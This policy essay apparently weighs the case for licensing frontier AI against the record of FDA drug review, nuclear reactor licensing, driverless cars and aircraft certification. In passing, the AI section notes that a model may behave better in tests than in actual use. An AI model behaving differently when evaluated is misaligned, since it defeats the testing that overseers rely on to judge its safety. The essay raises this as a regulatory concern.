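A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. Approving a harmful drug leads to identifiable victims, newspaper stories and congressional hearings. People who die waiting for a good drug make up the "invisible graveyard", and their families usually never learn that the drug existed. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings about approvals were too frequent to count.

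Incentives like these should make officials too cautious, and for much of the 1960s and 1970s they probably did. Wardell found that the United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. But the pressure can change, as it did when AIDS patients organised, protested at the agency and drew attention to the harm caused by delay. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that negotiating its budget with those companies gives them leverage over the agency. An AI regulator would face both kinds of pressure from the start, since AI companies have money and lobbyists and can tell the public exactly which model it is waiting for.

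### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA in 1973. He estimated how many new drugs would have appeared if Congress had not amended the 1938 drug law in 1962. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a model that predicted each year's new drugs from three variables. The most important was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. For the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, but the actual average was 16, down from 40 before the amendments. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones. He put the amendments' cost to consumers at $350–450 million and their benefits at $100 million.

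In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer shares Peltzman's view of the FDA but sets out the main objections to his study. Peltzman blames the law for the whole decline in new drugs, although the decline began some months before the law took effect and also happened abroad. The thalidomide disaster had frightened the public, and companies may have become more careful on their own. Peltzman also infers the value of drugs from their sales, but worthless patent medicines once sold very well. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, still found that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60 per cent, so Peltzman was probably right about the direction of the effect.

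His finding on useless drugs seems to hold up less well. After 1962 the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the medicines it had approved on safety grounds alone. It eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and the market had not driven these out.

Peltzman's study is also hard to use against AI licences because the 40 new drugs a year before 1962 already came to market under a licensing law. From 1938, no company could sell a new drug without first submitting evidence of safety to the FDA, though Klein and Tabarrok describe those decades as "a relatively free market". Peltzman's numbers are evidence against requiring proof of benefit and letting the agency take as long as it likes. They suggest that an industry can do well under a safety review with a deadline, which is closer to what most advocates of frontier AI licences want.

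### Thalidomide, Vioxx and faster review

A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. When an American licensee applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey asked for better evidence of safety because she had seen reports of nerve damage. The licensee spent more than a year pressing her for approval. By then doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. At least 10,000 children suffered them, very few of them American, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

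Critics of the FDA answer that Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market using powers the agency had held since 1938. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* concludes that the case did nothing to justify the 1962 law. That is correct, but it also means that safety licensing worked in the thalidomide case, and the AI debate is about safety licensing.

But Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects. The delay prevented harm because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug, and the danger emerged while she waited. A regulator learns nothing by waiting if nobody is using the product, so an AI agency that held a model back from everyone would learn only what its own tests could find. It would learn more by first allowing a release to a few users.

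Review failed with Vioxx, a Merck painkiller. The FDA approved it in 1999 after about six months, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Thierer could cite this as proof that approval does not guarantee safety, but after-the-fact remedies did no better. A trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, and Merck went on selling it for four years. Merck agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement in 2007.

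The FDA approved Vioxx after a 1992 law had sped up its drug reviews. The law introduced company fees, which let the agency hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The researchers' extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, is about 56,000 life-years. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is about three times that figure, though the method misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

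Some approvals of the period were hasty. The Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR* reports that FDA officials approved the blood pressure drug in 1997 after learning of 142 sudden deaths in an unfinished trial, without knowing how many of the dead had taken the drug rather than a placebo. The maker withdrew Posicor a year later because it interacted dangerously with other medicines. In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed their data.

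On balance, the reform supports the scholars' claim that delay kills. But the FDA became faster by hiring more people to do the same review, a remedy the scholars seldom recommend. By the late 1990s, researchers were suggesting that the drug lag might be disappearing.

### When delay pays

Gieringer tried to make the comparison in lives instead of dollars. He credited new drugs with lowering the American death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 between 1960 and 1977, figures he called best guesses. He then assumed that a delay postpones every later benefit by the same amount, so that a one-year delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year results in 1,000 deaths. On this basis, he estimated that FDA delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. From drug disasters in countries with looser rules, he estimated that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade. Those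 countries had drug regulators too, so his result concerns how strict a regulator should be, and he did not estimate what would happen without one.

A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that review stops a harmful product, *H* the harm avoided if it does, *B* the yearly benefit of a good product and *T* the delay in years. Delay pays when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

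Suppose a hypothetical drug has a 95 per cent chance of being effective and a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case review would stop it. If an effective drug would save 5,000 lives a year and review takes three years, the expected loss from delay is 0.95 × 5,000 × 3, or 14,250 lives. A harmful drug would have to kill more than 285,000 people for review to save more lives than it loses. If an effective drug would save 200 lives a year and review takes one year, that threshold falls to 3,800.

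An ordinary bad drug can reach the lower threshold, but hardly any drug could reach the higher one. This is why the scholars prefer examples like beta blockers, with a large benefit and a long wait. The threshold depends heavily on *T*, however. If review of the product that saves 5,000 lives a year took one month instead of three years, the threshold would drop from 285,000 deaths to about 7,900.

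*H* covers only the harm that would occur before someone noticed the problem and withdrew the product. Review is therefore easier to justify for a product that nobody can recall than for one with good after-the-fact remedies. The formula leaves out what people learn from the tests. It also leaves out products that companies never develop because approval costs too much, a loss that Peltzman's study suggests was large.

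### From molecules to models

Thierer and Chilson argue that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because the model could help with diagnosis, drug discovery, cybersecurity and much else. If so, *B* would be enormous. But a patient with an untreatable disease has no existing treatment to use, whereas someone waiting for a new AI model can keep using the last one and loses only the new model's added benefit during the wait. That loss could still be large, but it is much smaller than the whole value of AI. Thierer and Chilson also think it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models, which means that everyone else waits.

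The harder problem is whether a regulator could estimate *p* and *H* for AI at all. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, doubts it. He defines approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a government veto that depends on the results. In his essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he allows that the libertarian critics "may have it right".

His first concern, which supports the scholars' argument, is that AI models are less stable products than drugs. A drug is a particular molecule, so thousands of patients who take it provide evidence about the same thing. Updates change AI models, as Guha and colleagues noted, and users can alter them by further training or by connecting them to other software. Inspectors will miss dangerous versions if the law covers too many to examine carefully, and dangerous versions will escape review if it covers too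 few.

The probabilities are a deeper obstacle. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it, but medicine took a century or more to learn this. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that AI may cause harms that nobody has identified, let alone assigned odds. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. These problems make a licence less likely to catch a dangerous model, but they do not support the claim that delay would do more harm than good, because that claim also needs a value for *H*. Insurers and courts, on whom the scholars would rely instead, face the same unknown odds.

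Harm that can spread weakens the scholars' case against licensing. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers almost nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model. Because of that risk, Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, consider licences for development too. They add that a licence in one country would achieve little if developers could move to another, so licensing AI would need international agreement far more than licensing drugs does. Licensing AI would also need staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, compared with about thirty people at the federal centre that tests AI models.

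The case for drug freedom also depends on consent. Gieringer and the Competitive Enterprise Institute would let patients buy unapproved drugs that carry a clear warning, since people differ in the risks they will accept with their own bodies. A warning label on an AI model informs the buyer, but the victim may be a hospital the buyer attacks or a job applicant the buyer's software rejects. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, stresses this difference between the people who use an AI system and the people it is used on.

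AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency, and it finds the FDA's methods a better fit for particular AI applications than for general models. It most values the knowledge that the FDA forces companies to produce. Before drugs needed approval, their makers knew little about how they worked and had little reason to find out. Drug makers now run trials because they cannot sell without them, and doctors, researchers and rival firms benefit from the results. Thierer and Chilson favour voluntary testing of AI, which would produce some of this knowledge, but companies could stop testing when the results became embarrassing.

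Drug companies often behave this way after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

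## Nuclear power and driverless cars: what regulation delayed

The scholars accuse medical regulators of delay and nuclear regulators of ending an industry. In an R Street Institute interview, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" and says that Americans have "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since reactors still supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2019, but no new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016.

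### The learning curve

Thierer's explanation comes from J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Where Is My Flying Car?* argues that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A learning curve shows how the cost of making something falls as its makers gain experience. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer argues that precaution interrupts this learning by preventing the trial and error it requires.

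The usual formula for the cost of the *x*th unit is *C* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*), where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage saved at each doubling, is 100 × (1 − 2^(−*b*)). According to a post on the economist John Cochrane's blog (2021), the rate is typically 10 to 25 per cent, and nuclear power followed such a curve until about 1970. At 20 per cent, the eighth reactor would cost about half as much as the first.

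American reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) calculated a learning rate of minus 115 per cent from the costs of 107 plants, which means the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. At that rate, a plant would cost about ten times as much after three doublings. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so a shift towards more expensive designs doesn't explain the increase.

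These figures fit Hall's conclusion better than his mechanism. A regulator that stopped companies from building would keep them inexperienced and their costs high, but it would not make the fortieth reactor more expensive than the tenth. If regulation is to blame, it must have made each successive plant more expensive to build, and there is good evidence that it contributed to this.

### Rules, management and demand

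The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Many of the changes applied to plants already under construction. Workers tore out finished pipes and cables, and engineers redesigned the surrounding systems, while other crews waited.

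After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the authorities demanded still more changes. Reactors that were half-built at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study that attributed an earlier 176 per cent increase in costs, between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, to regulation.

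Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and poor planning both create much of this work. They tried to separate the causes only for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Direct interference from safety procedures accounted for about 30 per cent of that building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017.

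IFP treats that 30 per cent as regulation's minimum share of the cost increase for whole plants, but the study does not support this. The construction costs the researchers analysed made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. The figure also leaves out some safety costs, because the manufacturer Westinghouse later adopted a thicker and more expensive structure partly to make cooling safer.

Management also wasted a lot of labour. A 1980 study found that nuclear construction workers lost 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. Changing rules could explain much of the redoing, but not the missing tools. More recently, crews at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and an abandoned project in South Carolina laid concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. Vogtle's two new reactors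 cost about $35 billion.

A 2022 article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, concludes that the effects of regulation are difficult to separate from those of management and design. That seems right. Regulation was probably a major cause of the cost increase, especially when rules changed during construction, but no reliable figure exists for its share of the increase across whole plants.

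Slower growth in demand would have hurt the nuclear industry anyway. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and by less than half that afterwards. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, and new orders had dried up by 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Rising costs also contributed to the cancellations, so the effects of cost and demand overlap. Cheap gas later made recovery harder. The Cato Institute article estimates that electricity from a new reactor would cost more than electricity from a gas plant even if the reactor cost $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity to build, compared with more than $11,000 at Vogtle. At $4,000, a carbon tax averaging about $70 a tonne would close the gap if gas prices were high, but at lower gas prices it would have to exceed $107.

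The history of nuclear power also offers little support for relying on after-the-fact remedies. The Price–Anderson Act limits the industry's liability for an accident to about $13.5 billion, while the accident at Fukushima in Japan cost at least $200 billion. Without the limit, private investors might have refused to build reactors, so replacing licences with full liability could have produced a smaller industry.

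### France, South Korea and China

Other countries also license reactors, and most have had milder cost increases. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises its researchers' study of 349 reactors in seven countries, in which the United States was an outlier. In France, costs stayed fairly stable while builders repeated a design, but rose when they moved to a larger, more complicated one. South Korea's first commercial reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. By the late 1990s costs had fallen to $1,690, and reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost $1,762 to $2,061.

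The South Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, also object that overnight costs are incomplete and misleading. This partly supports Hall's argument, because overnight costs exclude the interest that accumulates while a plant is unfinished, and so omit some of the cost of slow approval.

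Even with these doubts, the comparison suggests that a country can require licences without costs rising as much as they did in the United States. France and South Korea settled on a few designs and built them repeatedly, while American utilities ordered dozens of designs from competing vendors. But in both countries a state-owned utility made those choices, so neither is a good example of permissionless innovation.

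China's experience raises doubt about the learning curve itself. In a talk at Harvard, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Shangwei Liu attributes China's falling costs mainly to replacing foreign equipment and labour with cheaper domestic supplies, and he found little learning by doing. If he is right, American companies might not have achieved the savings Hall expected even if regulators had left them alone.

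### Faster licences for reactors

Since 2024, American policy has moved toward the scholars' position. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to work faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for construction and operating licences, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

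The NRC (2026) completed a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, almost two years before Congress's deadline. It also granted the company TerraPower a construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor, the first such permit in decades. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect the framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

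Contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, often took years. Under a rule announced in October, they will begin while NRC staff are still reviewing the design, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel designs and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The main overhaul of reactor licensing is still a proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

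These reforms keep the licence requirement but shorten the wait. They cannot make a contractor finish its drawings before pouring concrete. To address the problem of the 1970s more directly, Pielke proposes requiring the NRC to find a substantial hazard before it orders design changes during construction. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns, however, that reform must not weaken public confidence in the NRC's independence.

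### Two bills and 278,000 deaths

The scholars' case on driverless cars is about lives more than money. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an April 2026 Washington Examiner article by Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, describes two failed federal bills from 2017, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. The bills would have created a national framework for judging the cars' safety and overridden some state rules. Unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups opposed them, and some warned that the public would become "crash test dummies".

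More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer place some of those deaths in the invisible graveyard, though they do not blame the bills' opponents for all of them. They believe that earlier adoption of driverless cars would have saved many lives, but they don't estimate how many.

If driverless cars had covered 1 per cent of all miles in those seven years, with 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,200 lives (278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). That is a serious loss, but it is less than 1 per cent of the number in the article's opening sentence.

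Even 1 per cent is a generous assumption. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so 1 per cent would be some 30 billion driverless miles. Waymo, the leading American operator, had driven about 57 million miles in total by January 2025. Average human drivers would have been involved in less than one fatal crash over that distance.

Frazier and Thierer could make a stronger argument about the long run. If driverless cars eventually cover half of all miles with the same safety advantage, they will prevent roughly 16,000 of 40,000 deaths a year. A law that delayed the whole of adoption by one year would then result in about 16,000 more deaths. Gieringer used this method for drugs. However, it would be hard to show that the failure of the bills delayed adoption by a year, or by any particular amount.

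### What the crash data show

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drove most. Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

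The authors work for the company, and the estimate for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. The result also applies only to one company's cars on the kinds of roads it had chosen. Comparing deaths directly requires far more driving. If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is 3/*r*. Using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

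Frazier and Thierer therefore have good reason to call today's driverless cars safer, at least in Waymo's case. They are wrong to suggest that Congress ignored clear evidence of this in 2017, because companies had hardly begun to run cars without a human inside. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian.

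Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows why one company's record can't represent the industry's. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

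The recall supports the scholars' view that problems can be remedied after the fact, since a software update could reach every car. But because the cars needed a permit, California could act before the update was ready and without waiting for a court.

### Whose permission did the cars need?

Most driverless cars did not need a federal licence. Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a vehicle is defective. A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals could meet those standards, and Waymo used such cars.

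Vehicles without normal controls generally needed a federal exemption, which covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. The SELF DRIVE Act would have gradually raised the limit to 100,000. General Motors applied in 2018 to run cars without steering wheels, then withdrew the application in 2020 before getting a decision. The failure of the bills may have discouraged investment in such vehicles, but it left in place the permissive federal rule for those with normal controls.

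State permits mattered more, and comparing Arizona with California helps separate their effect from that of immature technology. Arizona welcomed testing from 2015 and required no series of approvals like California's. Even so, Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public around Phoenix until October 2020, mostly because the technology was immature.

California required a human in every test car until April 2018. After that, companies needed permits from its motor vehicle department, and a permit from a second agency to carry paying passengers. In August 2023, Waymo won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, almost three years after it opened in Phoenix. The permits can explain at most part of that gap, because San Francisco's hills, fog and crowded streets are harder to drive in than Phoenix's suburbs. Now that the technology works,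 a state that withholds permission probably causes more delay than it would have in 2018.

Frazier and Thierer conclude that Congress should stop states from regulating how developers train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. The history of driverless cars only partly supports this. Different state rules slowed expansion, but they also let Waymo begin in Arizona while California was more cautious. A single national rule could have been as strict as California's.

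### Airliners and prior approval

Airliners are a good counterexample for critics of permissionless innovation. Before a new model can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify its design. The manufacturer also needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Engineers must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per flight hour.

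Flying became very safe under this regime. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Strict licensing did not prevent a large and innovative industry from developing, though the Wright brothers needed no licence to start it. Federal certification came only after the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aircraft makers supported because they wanted the public to trust flying.

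It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from certification. Flying remained dangerous for decades after certification began, so certification alone cannot explain the later gains in safety. More reliable jet engines helped, as did accident investigations, which led regulators to require equipment such as systems that warn pilots when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. An American partnership between government and industry, which studied past accidents and chose fixes, reported that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. That fall reflects many changes, some of them voluntary.

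Airlines also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's share price fell after crashes for which it was to blame, but not after others. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers, so market pressure does not always favour safety. These studies show that incentives matter, but not how much of airlines' safety is due to incentives and how much to certification. Incentives and certification also work together, because a crash investigation produces both a new requirement and a public record of who was at fault.

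Light aircraft, the branch of aviation that includes Hall's flying cars, fared worse. Frazier and Thierer blame "overregulation and excessive lawsuits" for the loss of flying cars. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline they blamed on liability costs. That year Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over light aircraft more than 18 years old. If lawsuits caused the decline, after-the-fact remedies can hold back a technology too.

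### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to check everything itself. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

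Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after most other countries had done so.

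Thierer could fairly cite the MAX as a case of regulatory capture, since Boeing influenced the agency meant to check its work. But commercial incentives also failed. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, and the prospect of such a loss had not led the company to use a second sensor. The accident investigation system, which had worked well for decades, did not get the aircraft grounded before the second crash.

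In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept certification but changed how the FAA delegates the work to manufacturers' employees. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also gives the agency a say in which employees may act on its behalf and forbids their managers from interfering with that work.
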